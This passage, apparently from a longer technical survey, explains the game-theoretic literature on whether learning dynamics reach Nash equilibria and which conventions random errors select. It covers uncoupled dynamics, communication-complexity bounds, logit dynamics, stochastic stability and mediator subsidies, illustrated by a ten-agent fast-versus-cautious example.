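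The theorem also gives equal weight to every possible configuration of preferences, so it can be true even if its conclusion fails for every game that someone cares about. The ten-agent game, for example, is not connected. If all the agents are fast and an outsider makes one cautious, only that agent gains by moving, and it switches straight back. After a similar push in a random game with ten players and two actions, each of the other nine players has a ½ chance of also gaining by moving. If the next mover is chosen at random among those who gain, the pushed player switches straight back only about one time in five.

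The difference comes from how preferences at neighbouring profiles are related. In a random game, a player's best response to one combination of actions is independent of their best response to the next. In the ten-agent game, an agent's best response changes only at the threshold of seven cautious others, so the agents return to the same equilibrium after a small push. The better equilibrium is easier to leave than to reach, because making three agents fast opens a path to all-fast, whereas an outsider has to make seven agents cautious to open a path back.

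Structure doesn't always prevent connectedness, as the ring shows. Johnston and colleagues suggest studying anonymous and graphical games next. The practical test for a particular system is whether one agent's change of action gives others a reason to change theirs, and whether these changes continue until the system reaches the other equilibrium.

### Letting dissatisfied players experiment

Every finite game has paths to an equilibrium if players may switch to strategies that are not best responses. In a satisficing path, a player who is already best-responding must keep their strategy, while a dissatisfied player may switch to any strategy, including a mixed one or one that earns less. *Paths to Equilibrium in Games* (Yongacoglu, Pavel and colleagues, 2024) proves that from any starting profile of a finite game with n players, some satisficing path reaches a Nash equilibrium in at most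 n steps.

Their proof makes more players dissatisfied at each step, because dissatisfied players are free to change strategy. In the earlier pursuer-evader game, where best responses cycle forever, suppose each player earns 1 for success and 0 for failure. If both are on road A, the pursuer is satisfied and the evader is not. If the evader switches to choosing A with probability 0.4 and B with probability 0.6, the evader is still dissatisfied, since B for certain would be better, and the pursuer is now dissatisfied too, since B has become the better choice. Both may then jump to the equilibrium, where each chooses either road with equal probability.

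In some games the process stops while a few players are still satisfied, because the dissatisfied players cannot make anyone else dissatisfied without satisfying at least one of themselves. The dissatisfied players then move to an equilibrium of the smaller game in which the satisfied players keep their strategies fixed. The hardest part of the proof is showing that the satisfied players remain satisfied after this move.

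Finding an equilibrium can still be hard even when a short path leads to it. The last step may require all the players to jump to the equilibrium together, and somebody has to compute it first, which is PPAD-hard in general. The path in the proof is also chosen with knowledge of the whole game. Players who experiment at random could find such a path, but the theorem puts no limit on how long that would take. It is an open question whether similar paths always exist when players who are within a small ε of a best response must also keep their current strategies, as they might if they can only estimate their payoffs.

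The theorem also does not imply that an outsider can choose which equilibrium is reached. In the ten-agent game, if six or fewer agents are cautious, the fast agents are satisfied and remain so whatever the cautious ones do. Every satisficing path that starts there and reaches an equilibrium therefore ends at all-fast. With exactly seven cautious agents, all ten are dissatisfied and could jump together to either equilibrium. At all-fast, every agent is satisfied, so a satisficing path that starts there never moves.

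## Learning rules that would always reach a Nash equilibrium

The satisficing paths of Yongacoglu and colleagues reach an equilibrium because somebody who knows the whole game picks the steps. A learning rule would have to lead players there without such a guide. Economists and mathematicians were looking for a rule that works in every game even before Nash proved his theorem, partly because such a rule would explain why we should expect equilibria in practice. Nash's 1950 proof starts from a simple adjustment rule, but players who follow it may cycle forever.

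### Players who know only their own payoffs

In *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, Hart and Mas-Colell (2003) found a general reason for these failures. They call a rule uncoupled if each player's adjustments may depend on what everyone is doing and on the player's own payoffs, but not on anyone else's. Best responses, the replicator dynamic and no-regret learning are all uncoupled.

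They proved that no uncoupled rule reaches equilibrium in every game, even among games with exactly one equilibrium. The theorem covers rules that meet these conditions:

- Play changes continuously and without randomness.
- Each player's rate of change is a smooth function of the current mixed strategies, so earlier play has no influence.
- Near the equilibrium, small disturbances die out exponentially fast.

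The proof uses a three-agent game that James Jordan introduced in 1993. Suppose agent 1 wants to use a different protocol from agent 2, agent 2 from agent 3, and agent 3 from agent 1. Each agent earns 1 if it succeeds and 0 otherwise. In the only equilibrium, each agent chooses the cautious protocol with probability ½.

Now suppose agent 3 earns 1.1 instead of 1 when it is cautious and agent 1 is fast. To keep agent 3 indifferent, agent 1 must be cautious with probability 1.1/2.1, or about 0.52, while the other two stay at ½. A convergent rule must leave agent 1 at 0.52 in this new game. But agent 1's payoffs are the same in both games, so an uncoupled rule must also leave it at 0.52 in the original game, where it should return to ½. Other small changes to agent 3's payoff show that the rule must also leave agent 1 at every other probability close to ½.

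So when the other two are at ½, agent 1 does not tend to correct its own small errors, and the same is true of agents 2 and 3. If agent i's probability xᵢ changes at the rate fᵢ(x), this means ∂fᵢ/∂xᵢ = 0 at the equilibrium for all three agents. The sum of these derivatives equals the sum of the system's eigenvalues, which describe how fast small disturbances grow or shrink. Disturbances die out only if every eigenvalue has a negative real part, which is impossible when the eigenvalues sum to zero, so the equilibrium is not stable.

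The obstacle is that players do not know each other's payoffs. If they did, they could work out the equilibrium and move straight towards it. The argument does not require players to pursue their own interests.

Giving players some internal memory helps only partly. *Higher-Order Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (2023) shows that for any mixed equilibrium, some uncoupled rule with extra internal variables makes it stable, but that each such rule fails in some other game. In an example from *Higher-Order Uncoupled Learning Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* (2025), an anticipatory version of the replicator dynamic can reach the mixed equilibrium of a four-player game, but can't reach the same equilibrium in a related game with the same payoff matrices.

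### Finding an equilibrium by random search

Players who may randomise can do better. In *Stochastic uncoupled dynamics and Nash equilibrium*, Hart and Mas-Colell (2006) studied players who move in rounds and see one another's actions. If the players recall only the last round, no fixed uncoupled rule is certain to reach a pure equilibrium in every game that has one.

The reason is that a player who is already best-responding may have to keep the same action. In another game with the same payoffs for that player, the current profile could be the only equilibrium, and moving would then be a mistake. In one of their games, three players each earn 6 if they all choose the same particular action, and at most 4 otherwise. From some starting profiles, only one player at a time is ever dissatisfied, so the three never arrive at that action together. Johnston and colleagues show that, in games without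 ties, the impossibility holds exactly when there are four or more players, or three players who have at least three actions each.

Recalling one more round is enough. If everyone has just repeated their previous action and a player's action is a best response, that player repeats it. Otherwise, the player chooses at random. Eventually the players play the same pure equilibrium twice in a row by chance, and then they stay there.

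If the ten agents followed this rule from a random start, they would need about half a million rounds on average to reach an equilibrium. Twenty agents in a similar game would need about 500 billion. The ten agents would be about equally likely to end up at all-fast or all-cautious, but if they had already played all-fast for two rounds, they would never leave it.

Mixed equilibria are harder to reach. With a long enough fixed recall, the long-run frequencies of play can settle at an approximate equilibrium, but the probabilities players use in each round may not. Suppose every round a player remembers shows the same profile. That profile may be the only equilibrium in one game, while in another it may have repeated by chance during mixed play. If the player's own payoffs are the same in both games, the player can't tell whether to keep randomising. Hart and Mas-Colell avoid this problem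 by letting players store a record of an equilibrium they have found, as well as the most recent rounds.

These rules work because players sometimes try actions that look bad. Hart and Mas-Colell note that just forbidding each player to use their currently worst action would prevent convergence in the three-player game above.

### How much the players have to tell one another

Communication complexity measures how many bits people must exchange to solve a problem when each knows only part of the input and can compute without limit. In uncoupled learning, players reveal information about their payoffs only through their actions, so the number of bits they must exchange limits how fast they can learn. Hart and Mansour used this limit in *The Communication Complexity of Uncoupled Nash Equilibrium Procedures* (2007) to show that the long searches are unavoidable in general.

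Their proof for pure equilibria divides n players with two actions each into two teams. Each team has a private list of profiles. If the current profile is on a team's list, all its members earn 2. If not, two of its members play matching pennies, in which one wants their actions to match and the other wants them to differ, so one of them always gains by switching. The pure equilibria are therefore the profiles on both lists. Finding out whether two lists drawn from 2ⁿ possible profiles overlap takes 2ⁿ bits of communication in the worst case.

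The players reveal at most n bits a round, so they need at least 2ⁿ/n rounds. With sixty players and one round a second, that is about 600 million years. In games where each player has four actions and every sequence of improving moves must end, the number of bits the players must reveal still grows exponentially, as 2 to the power n/2.

For mixed equilibria, Hart and Mansour constructed a family of games in which player 1 always has the same payoffs but needs a different equilibrium probability in each game. There are so many games that player 1 must receive about 2ⁿ⁻² bits to identify the right probability. This argument depends on the players reaching the equilibrium exactly.

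*Communication complexity of approximate Nash equilibria* (Babichenko and Rubinstein, 2016) removed that restriction. It showed that, for some fixed ε > 0, n players must exchange at least 2^(εn) bits to reach a profile in which nobody can gain more than ε by deviating. This holds even if the players may randomise and a fraction ε of them may do whatever they like. The proof starts from the problem of finding the end of a line in a network, and splits the network's description between two parties so that neither can follow a line alone. It then turns this problem into a game whose approximate equilibria reveal an end. In two-player games, the number of bits grows as a small power of the number of actions.

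The size of the payoff table, which grows exponentially with the number of players, does not by itself explain these bounds. Hart and Mansour showed that players can reach a correlated equilibrium of the same games by exchanging a number of bits that grows only polynomially with the number of players. Checking a proposed Nash equilibrium also takes little communication, because each player needs to report only whether they could gain by switching.

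### The 2023 impossibility theorem

Suppose instead that the players know everything about the game and may coordinate their adjustments. Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023), in *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics*, proved that in some games, still no deterministic rule converges to the Nash equilibria. Their example is a two-player game with these payoffs, the row player's first:

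| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1, 1 | 0, −1 | −1, 1 |
| Row 2 | −1, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, 0 |
| Row 3 | 1, −1 | 0, −1 | −2, −2 |

Six of the nine cells are pure equilibria. Starting at row 1, column 1, we can visit them all by changing one player's action at a time: (1, 1), (1, 3), (2, 3), (2, 2), (3, 2), (3, 1) and back to (1, 1). At each change, the player who switches is indifferent between the old and new actions, and every mixture of the two is also an equilibrium, so the equilibria form a closed loop.

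The theorem applies to continuous rules that leave players where they are at every equilibrium. Such a rule converges, in the theorem's sense, if there is a continuous measure of progress, called a Lyapunov function, that falls whenever the players are not at an equilibrium and has the same value at all equilibria that are connected to one another. The function therefore has the same value all round the loop. A convergent rule would eventually carry every profile into a thin ring around the loop, in effect deforming the whole space of mixed profiles into that ring. No continuous rule can do this, because the space is solid, like a ball, and the ring has a hole.

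Both the game and the definition of convergence are restrictive. The game is degenerate, meaning that it has more ties between best responses than games normally have, and almost any small change to the payoffs would remove the extra ties. Milionis and colleagues give a simple rule that does converge in nondegenerate games. It picks one equilibrium and moves the players straight towards it, at a speed proportional to the total they could gain by best-responding.

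In the game above, this rule also leads from every starting point to some equilibrium, but it fails the stronger definition because some paths start next to one equilibrium on the loop and cross the interior to reach another. A measure of progress that has the same value everywhere on the loop can't keep falling all along such a path.

Milionis and colleagues extended the theorem to approximate equilibria, and this version covers some nondegenerate games too. But it assumes that the rule keeps players in place at every approximate equilibrium, even if some of them could still gain a little by changing strategy. None of their results cover rules that use randomness.

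Convergence alone doesn't guarantee that players move toward higher payoffs. If a designer chose all-cautious as the target of the straight-line rule, the rule would take the ten agents there from almost any starting profile, even if most of the moves lowered the payoffs of the agents making them. The agents would stay at all-fast, however, because none of them could gain by switching. Milionis and colleagues suspect that finding a convergent rule becomes NP-hard if players must move toward higher payoffs whenever they can.

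### Rules whose steps are easy to compute

Players can move straight towards an equilibrium only after somebody has found it. *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2026) therefore asks whether a convergent rule can be locally tractable, meaning that players can compute the next step from any profile in polynomial time, though the number of steps may still be exponential. Its results mainly concern two-player games.

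They proved that if the straight-line rule were locally tractable in every game, then P = PPAD. This is because the players' first step reveals a line that contains an equilibrium, and a fast algorithm can find the equilibria on a given line.

For example, take the earlier two-agent game, in which a fast agent earns 3, and a cautious agent earns 4 if the other is cautious too and 0 otherwise. At a profile where agent 1 is cautious with probability 0.25 and agent 2 with probability 0.5, the rule raises agent 1's probability twice as fast as agent 2's. The target must then lie on the line

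(0.25 + 2λ, 0.5 + λ).

At an equilibrium neither agent can gain by switching, so agent 1's gain from switching to caution, and its gain from switching to speed, must not be positive:

(0.75 − 2λ)(4λ − 1) ≤ 0 and (0.25 + 2λ)(1 − 4λ) ≤ 0.

Agent 2 has two similar conditions. Only λ = 0.25 satisfies all four, so the target is the mixed equilibrium where each agent is cautious with probability 0.75.

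Every two-player game gives quadratic conditions like these. An algorithm by Ruta Mehta sorts the points where the quadratics equal zero. Each condition is either true or false throughout the gap between neighbouring points, so there are few cases to check. By contrast, finding an equilibrium in a subspace whose dimension grows with the game is NP-hard.

Biggar and colleagues also constructed a family of convergent rules that use all the equilibria. Each rule cuts the space of profiles into slabs, with a cut through every second equilibrium. A nondegenerate game has an odd number of equilibria, so this leaves one inside each slab, and the rule moves players roughly towards the one in their own slab. Near each cut, the rule adjusts the directions of movement so that they change continuously from one slab to the next.

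If the game has only one equilibrium, there are no cuts and the rule always points straight at it. If there are several, the bending means that the direction from a random profile almost certainly misses them all. We could therefore almost certainly correctly determine whether the game has only one equilibrium by picking a random profile, computing one step and checking whether the resulting line contains an equilibrium. Because this question is NP-hard, a locally tractable rule of this kind would imply NP = RP, which few theorists believe. RP is the class of problems that a fast randomised algorithm can solve with a small chance of error in one direction.

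Another of their theorems covers any rule with an efficiently computable measure of progress. If such a rule always reached an equilibrium, one could be found by repeatedly improving that measure, so PPAD would lie inside PLS and therefore equal CLS. Theorists widely believe this is false too. Rosenthal's potential is such a measure for congestion games, but the theorem implies that no comparable measure is likely to exist for all games.

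### The Impossibility Conjecture

Without an efficient measure of progress, the question remains open. Biggar and colleagues conjecture that if every game has a locally tractable rule that converges to a Nash equilibrium, then P = PPAD. The known hardness results don't settle this, because a rule whose steps are easy to compute might still take exponentially long to reach an equilibrium.

Biggar and colleagues also explain why the conjecture may be hard to prove. A black-box proof would treat the rule as a device that returns the next step from any profile, and show how to find an equilibrium with a polynomial number of queries to it. The proofs about straight lines and slabs work this way.

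They describe the attempt as a contest between a prover, Bob, and an adversary, Alice. Bob names profiles, and Alice gives the next step from each. She always answers with an exponentially small step in the direction of Nash's adjustment rule. Bob could have computed this step himself, so he learns nothing from her. Afterwards, Alice must produce a convergent rule that fits all her answers. She draws a tiny ball around each profile that Bob named. Outside the balls, her rule jumps straight to an equilibrium. Inside them, it changes gradually from her earlier answer to that jump.

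The rule could fail only if play cycled among the balls. Biggar and colleagues show that an equilibrium would then lie extremely close to a line through two profiles that Bob could compute, so he could have used the line algorithm to find an approximate equilibrium. Alice therefore wins unless P = PPAD. The conjecture may still be true, but a proof would probably have to examine how the rule computes its steps.

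### Whether hardness predicts behaviour

Computer scientists, including Daskalakis and colleagues, often infer that players won't reach an equilibrium that is too hard to compute. According to Biggar and colleagues, economists commonly reply that the players "will eventually get there" despite the difficulty.

Hardness alone does not refute the economists' reply. Milionis and colleagues point out that some systems with easily computed steps converge to points that are PSPACE-complete to find. To infer from hardness that players won't reach an equilibrium, one must also assume that they would have to reach it in a reasonable number of steps. But if "eventually" means an exponential number of rounds, the equilibrium is a poor prediction of what anyone will observe. The Impossibility Conjecture, if true, would strengthen the case against the reply, because it would make even slow convergence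 unlikely for deterministic rules with easily computed steps.

The lower bounds based on computation assume that P differs from PPAD, or something similar. Those based on communication need no such assumption, but they apply when players have private payoffs with no known structure. In a succinct game, players could announce their payoff rules, and the difficulty would then be computing an equilibrium. Babichenko and Rubinstein note that computing one is PPAD-hard in some succinct games, even for approximate equilibria with a fixed tolerance.

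A more convincing reply is that many games of interest have structure that helps learning rules converge. Hart and Mas-Colell list two-player zero-sum games, two-player potential games and games that players can solve by repeatedly discarding dominated actions. In each of these, some uncoupled rule always converges. Johnston and colleagues add that a simple rule succeeds in nearly all random games with many players and a pure equilibrium. The ten agents are playing a potential game, and they quickly reach an equilibrium if they take turns to best-respond. However, that equilibrium may be all-fast, and none of the convergence results above require a rule to choose the better equilibrium.

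Settling for a looser form of equilibrium helps only sometimes. Finding an approximate Nash equilibrium is still hard in general, and theorists had conjectured that it stays hard even if a small share of players may ignore their own interests. *Exploring the Tractability Frontier of Hylland-Zeckhauser Models* (2026) notes that OpenAI has announced a proof of the original form of this conjecture, known as PCP for PPAD. If the conjecture holds and PPAD problems take nearly exponential time, finding an approximate equilibrium of this kind takes time almost exponential in the number of players, according to *The Fine-Grained Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium and Free Games* (2026). This would hold even when each player has two actions and interacts with at most three others.

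Correlated equilibrium is a more promising target than Nash equilibrium because uncoupled learners can approach it. Hart and Mas-Colell tentatively suggest that some coordination must appear either in the kind of equilibrium or in the learning rule.

Other researchers would give up equilibrium as the prediction and study where learning leads. *From Nash Equilibria to Chain Recurrent Sets* (Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2018) proposed using sets of profiles among which play can keep returning if tiny disturbances shift it along the way. Biggar and colleagues propose describing a game by a function that takes a probability distribution over starting points and gives the probability that the replicator dynamic ends at each attractor. They conjecture that a polynomial-time algorithm can find the attractors of every game. For the ten agents, this function would give the probability of ending at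 all-fast from any given distribution over starting points, which a list of Nash equilibria does not provide.

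## Waiting for random errors to change a convention

None of the ten agents has a reason to leave all-fast on its own, but an agent may still do so by mistake. If enough agents make the same mistake at about the same time, the rest will follow. In the early 1990s economists used such rare errors to predict which convention (an equilibrium that a whole population has settled into) will prevail in the long run.

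Suppose the agents review their protocols one at a time, in random order. An agent usually chooses a best response, but with a small probability ε it chooses the other protocol. An agent prefers caution only when at least seven others are cautious, so leaving all-fast takes seven errors and leaving all-cautious takes three. As ε shrinks, the chance of seven errors falls roughly in proportion to ε⁷ and the chance of three errors to ε³. In the long run, the time the agents spend at all-cautious is therefore about ε⁴ of the time they spend at all-fast, or one hundred-millionth when ε = 0.01.

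A state is stochastically stable if the long-run share of time spent in it does not approach zero as the error rate approaches zero. Here, all-fast is the only stochastically stable state.

Two papers established this method. In *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (Mailath, Kandori and Rob, 1993), more successful strategies spread through a finite population while mutations keep occurring. In *The Evolution of Conventions* (Young, 1993), players reply to an incomplete record of past play and occasionally err. In both models, rare errors typically select the risk-dominant equilibrium in two-player games with two actions and two strict equilibria. In a symmetric game, this is the equilibrium whose action does better against an opponent who chooses by tossing a coin. In the earlier two-agent game, caution earns 2 on average against such an opponent and speed earns 3, so speed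 is risk-dominant, although both agents would earn more if both were cautious. Risk dominance has no single agreed extension to games with many players. According to *Coordination problems on networks revisited* (2021), researchers usually replace it with stochastic stability.

With more than two conventions, counting errors takes more care, because the easiest route from one to another may pass through a third. *Improved Trial and Error Learning for Random Games* (Taupin, Leturc and Le Martret, 2025) sets out the general method. A transition has resistance r if its probability shrinks like εʳ. For each convention, one finds the lowest total resistance of any set of transitions that gives every other convention a route to it. The conventions with the smallest such total are stochastically stable. For the ten agents, the totals are 3 for all-fast and 7 for all-cautious.

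### The logit rule and the potential barrier

It may be unrealistic for an agent to make a disastrous mistake as often as a trivial one. Under the logit rule, a randomly chosen agent picks each action with a probability proportional to

exp(β × payoff),

given what the others are doing. At β = 0 the agent chooses at random, and as β grows it almost always chooses a best response. With β = 10, an agent reviewing its protocol at all-fast chooses caution with probability 0.0015, since that would cost it 0.65. At all-cautious, choosing speed costs only 0.25, and an agent does so with probability 0.076.

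In a potential game, the long-run probability of a profile x under this rule is proportional to exp(β × Φ(x)), where Φ is the potential. As β grows, the probability concentrates on the profiles with the highest potential. For the ten agents, Φ is 0 when all are fast, −2.45 when seven are cautious and −2 when all are cautious. At β = 10, all ten are fast 98.5% of the time and all ten are cautious about two billionths of the time.

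The potential also indicates how long a change of convention takes. The agents have to cross a barrier of 2.45 to leave all-fast, the drop in potential from 0 to −2.45, but a barrier of only 0.45 to leave all-cautious. When errors are rare, the expected waiting time grows like exp(β × barrier). At β = 10, this factor is e²⁴·⁵, or about 44 billion, for leaving all-fast and e⁴·⁵, or about 90, for leaving all-cautious.

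They leave out how many agents could make each error. Solving exactly for the expected times gives about 13 billion reviews to get from all-fast to all-cautious and 73 to get back. At one review a second, the first move takes about 420 years and the second just over a minute. An outsider could avoid the wait by paying agents to cross the barrier.

If a cautious agent earns m/n in a population of n, the barrier out of all-fast is about 0.28n, rising from 5.25 for twenty agents to 27.75 for a hundred. Because the barrier appears in an exponent, the waiting time grows exponentially with the number of agents. For a hundred agents at β = 10, it is roughly 10¹⁰⁷ reviews.

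### The prediction depends on the errors

In the ten-agent game, random errors favour the equilibrium that is worse for everyone. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) lists this tendency among the ways agents that learn independently can do worse than a central planner would.

Errors can also remove a bad equilibrium. Suppose two jobs each take 1 minute on their own machine and 100 on the other's, and each finishes when its machine has processed everything on it. Having both jobs on the wrong machine is an equilibrium, because a job that switched alone would take 101 minutes instead of 100. But an error there adds only 1 minute to the job's time, while an error when both jobs are on the right machines adds 100. The logit rule therefore selects the fast arrangement. Chung, Ligett and colleagues study games of this kind in *The Price of Stochastic Anarchy*, and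 use stochastic stability to separate equilibria that survive imperfect play from those that don't.

The convention selected also depends on when agents err. James Bergin and Barton Lipman proved in 1996 that a suitable choice of error rates can select any stable state of the process without errors, as *Coalitional stochastic stability* (2008) recounts. Suppose each of the ten agents errs with probability ε when seven or fewer are cautious and ε³ when eight or more are. The three errors needed to leave all-cautious now have a total resistance of 9, compared with 7 for leaving all-fast, so all-cautious becomes the stochastically stable convention. Predicting a convention this way therefore requires a reason to believe in a particular pattern of errors.

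A designer can use the same freedom to favour good outcomes. Under Taupin and colleagues' rule, each agent sees only its own payoffs. It occasionally tries another action and may adopt it if its payoff rises, but it stops experimenting once it earns the maximum of 1. If some profile gives everyone the maximum, play reaches such a profile with probability 1 and stays there. This guarantee assumes that every group of agents can always be affected by what the rest do. The ten-agent game violates this assumption because a fast agent earns 0.75 whatever the others do.

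All-cautious would still be permanent once reached, since everyone earns 1 there. But from all-fast, at least eight agents would have to experiment in the same round before any of them saw an improvement. If each experiments in 1% of rounds, that happens about once in 2 × 10¹⁴ rounds, so the new stochastically stable equilibrium would take a very long time to reach.

*Learning with Episodic Hypothesis Testing in General Games* (2025) describes another rule of this kind. Players hold beliefs about one another, respond to those beliefs, and occasionally explore. As exploration becomes rare, the rule selects the approximate equilibria that maximise the lowest transformed payoff of any player. This would favour all-cautious if the transformation preserves the order of payoffs.

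### Local interaction

So far every agent has responded to the whole population. Glenn Ellison compared this case in 1993 with one where agents sit in a ring and respond only to their neighbours. He found that a change of convention can take extremely long when agents respond to everyone, but can be much faster in a ring.

To see why, suppose each of a hundred agents plays the two-agent game with all its partners and earns the average payoff. A cautious agent earns 4 against a cautious partner and nothing against a fast one. A fast agent earns 3 in the original game and 1.5 in a second version, where caution is risk-dominant. The table gives the fewest errors that can lead from each convention to the other if every other move is a best response.

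| Payoff from speed | Partners | Errors from all-fast to all-cautious | Errors from all-cautious to all-fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Everyone | 75 | 25 |
| 3 | Two neighbours in a ring | 50 | 1 |
| 1.5 | Everyone | 38 | 62 |
| 1.5 | Two neighbours in a ring | 1 | 50 |

In the last row, one agent becomes cautious by mistake. Each of its neighbours now has one cautious partner, so it would earn 2 on average from caution and 1.5 from speed. If a neighbour moves before the first agent switches back, each of the two has the other as a cautious partner, and caution can spread round the ring without further errors. A larger ring doesn't need more errors, and it has more places where the change can start.

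But this helps only the risk-dominant convention. When speed earns 3, a single error is enough to start the collapse of the all-cautious convention, and returning to it still takes 50 errors. A designer who wants agents to stay cautious in that game would do better to let each one respond to the whole population.

Montanari and Saberi (2008), in *Convergence to Equilibrium in Local Interaction Games and Ising Models*, extended the comparison to arbitrary networks using a measure called tilted cutwidth, which builds on ordinary cutwidth. As agents switch to the new action one at a time, the number of links between those who have switched and those who have not reaches some maximum. The cutwidth is the smallest maximum that any order of switching achieves. It is 2 for a ring of any size, but 2,500 for a hundred agents all linked to one another. The tilted cutwidth subtracts a credit for each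 agent who has already switched, because the new action's advantage builds up as more agents adopt it.

Montanari and Saberi showed that the time to reach the equilibrium with the highest potential grows exponentially with the tilted cutwidth of the slowest part of the network. This time is very short for networks that fit into a space of few dimensions, such as a grid where people are linked only to their neighbours. Long-range links, which help diseases and news spread, can slow the spread of a new convention because they expose its first adopters to more people who still follow the old one.

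Which equilibrium agents reach also depends on how they learn. *Coordination problems on networks revisited* reports that in a ring, noisy best responses lead to the risk-dominant equilibrium, while some imitation rules tend to lead to the one with the highest payoffs.

### When errors are common

Gabriel Kreindler and Peyton Young showed in 2013 that a convention can also change quickly when everyone interacts with everyone. Under the logit rule, if the new action's payoff advantage is large enough and errors are common enough, the expected waiting time has a bound that does not depend on population size. Ordinary errors are then enough to move the population out of the old convention, without an unlikely coincidence.

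Take the version where speed earns 1.5, with a large population in which everyone interacts with everyone. If a share x is cautious, an agent reviewing its protocol chooses caution with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−β(4x − 1.5))).

As long as this exceeds x, caution spreads. At β = 1.5, an agent in the all-fast state errs about 10% of the time, and the condition holds until 97% of the population is cautious. Caution reaches 90% after about nine reviews per agent, whether there are a thousand agents or a billion. At β = 3, the error rate in the all-fast state is about 1%, and the share of cautious agents stalls at 1.3%. In a large population, further change then requires a rare coincidence, and the wait grows exponentially with population size. The critical value of β is about 1.93, where agents in the all-fast state err about 5% of the time.

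The same effect can destroy a good convention. In the game where a cautious agent earns m/n, if a hundred agents all start out cautious and β = 10, about 8% of reviews go wrong at first. Once 8% of the agents are fast, caution earns only 0.92 and the error rate rises to 15%, which makes caution still less attractive. The convention collapses no more slowly in a larger population, even though the potential has a barrier there. Looking only at the barrier's height is therefore misleading when many agents err often.

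### Mixing times and metastability

Under the logit rule, every game has a long-run distribution that doesn't depend on where play starts. The mixing time measures how soon this distribution describes actual play. It is the number of steps after which, from any starting profile, the probability of every event is within 1/4 of its long-run value.

*Convergence to Equilibrium of Logit Dynamics for Strategic Games* (Auletta, Ferraioli and colleagues, 2012) proves that the mixing time in potential games is at most a polynomial in the number of players multiplied by a factor exponential in β and in the largest difference in potential. Some potential games nearly reach this bound, so their mixing time grows without limit as errors become rarer. If every player has a dominant action, the mixing time has an upper bound that doesn't depend on β, although that bound can still be exponential in the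 number of players. For coordination games on a network, the bound is exponential in β and the network's cutwidth.

Before that time has passed, play may look settled. At β = 50, the long-run probability of all-cautious is about e⁻¹⁰⁰. Yet ten agents who start there would take about 300 million reviews on average to all become fast, which is about ten years at one review a second. An observer during those years would reasonably call all-cautious the outcome of the game.

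Auletta, Ferraioli and colleagues (2011), in *Metastability of Logit Dynamics for Coordination Games*, call a distribution over profiles metastable if play that starts from it stays close to it for a given, long time. They also measure how quickly play gets close to such a distribution. In a coordination game where everyone interacts with everyone and neither action is risk-dominant, each of the two conventions is metastable for longer than any polynomial in the number of players, if errors are rare enough. Play that starts with a large enough majority for one action gets close to that convention in polynomial time.

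In a ring, play from any starting profile approaches a metastable distribution in polynomial time. This distribution is a mixture of the two conventions. If the actions are equally attractive, the probability of each convention is close to the share of agents who started with its action. If one action is risk-dominant, a fixed number of initial adopters is enough to make its convention almost certain, however large the ring. Committed minorities have a similar effect among language models, although the adopters in the ring are free to switch back. For predictions over a useful period, the starting profile can therefore matter more than which convention is stochastically stable.

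### Computing the long-run prediction

With two actions and interchangeable agents, the state is just the number of cautious agents. *Simple Formulas for Stationary Distributions and Stochastically Stable States* (Sandholm, 2006) gives formulas for such populations, so no search is necessary.

For other processes, one could compute the long-run distribution at smaller and smaller error rates and look for a limit. Wicks and Greenwald (2012), in *An Algorithm for Computing Stochastically Stable Distributions*, warn that rounding errors can make the results appear to approach the wrong limit. Their algorithm, the first exact one, sets the error rate to zero, merges states that play moves between without errors, rescales the remaining transitions, and repeats until one state is left. Undoing the merges then gives the share of time spent in each original state. Hakim and colleagues use a similar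 merging step to compute where play ends up.

These methods need a list of all the states, and a hundred agents with their own payoff rules and two actions each have 2¹⁰⁰ profiles. In congestion games there is a shortcut, because the stochastically stable profiles under the logit rule are those that minimise Rosenthal's potential (costs reverse the sign). But finding such a profile can be hard as well. Bilò, Fanelli and colleagues (2024), in *Minimizing Rosenthal's Potential in Monotone Congestion Games*, determined when:

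- If delays rise with the number of users, the problem is in P when each player uses one resource, and also when players use up to two and all have the same options.
- It is NP-hard when players use up to two resources and have different options, or when they use three or more.
- If delays fall as more players join, it is NP-hard even when each player chooses between two single resources and all resources have the same delay function. It is in P if all players have the same options and the number of resources each can use is bounded.

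Finding the equilibrium that the errors select can therefore be harder than finding some pure equilibrium, which is a PLS problem. Approximately minimizing the potential doesn't solve this, because as errors become rarer, the long-run probability of any profile whose potential is above the minimum falls to zero, however small the difference. When delays grow linearly, an algorithm can find a profile whose potential is at most 1.5 times the minimum, and no polynomial-time method can guarantee a better factor unless P = NP.

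Bilò and colleagues also proved that every pure equilibrium has the same potential if all players have the same options, each player uses one resource, and a resource's delay never falls as more players use it. For example, all three equilibria of the three drivers on two roads have a potential of 40, so the logit rule does not select among them, and each has a long-run probability of one third as errors vanish.

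## Subsidising a population from one equilibrium to another

At the error rate in the earlier example, the ten agents would take about 420 years to get from all-fast to all-cautious. An outsider with money could bring about the same change in a few rounds. *Cost Minimization for Equilibrium Transition* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) calls this outsider the mediator and studies how little it has to spend. The paper compares the starting equilibrium to a country where everyone drives petrol or diesel cars, and the target to one where everyone has changed to electric cars. The payments could be tax benefits for drivers and funds for installing chargers.

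### The cost of a step and of a path

The model has one row player with m strategies and k column players with n strategies each. The row player uses the same strategy against all the column players and adds up its payoffs. The column players all have the same payoff function, and each one's payoff depends only on its own strategy and the row player's.

Everyone moves at once, and an unpaid player best-responds to the previous round. To get a different move, the mediator pays the player's shortfall. If the previous round's choices were r and c₁, …, cₖ, then moving the players to r′ and c′₁, …, c′ₖ costs

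[maxₐ Σⱼ R(a, cⱼ) − Σⱼ R(r′, cⱼ)] + Σⱼ [max_b C(r, b) − C(r, c′ⱼ)],

where R and C are the payoff tables of the row and column players. The cost of a path is the sum of these costs over all its rounds. Earlier work on k-implementation had looked at payments in a single round.

For example, suppose a fuel company runs either petrol pumps or chargers, and ten drivers each choose a petrol or an electric car. The company earns 1 for each car it can serve. A petrol car is worth 2 to its driver if there are pumps and 0 if there are only chargers. An electric car is worth 3 if there are chargers and 1 if the driver has to charge it at home. Pumps with ten petrol cars is one equilibrium, and chargers with ten electric cars is another.

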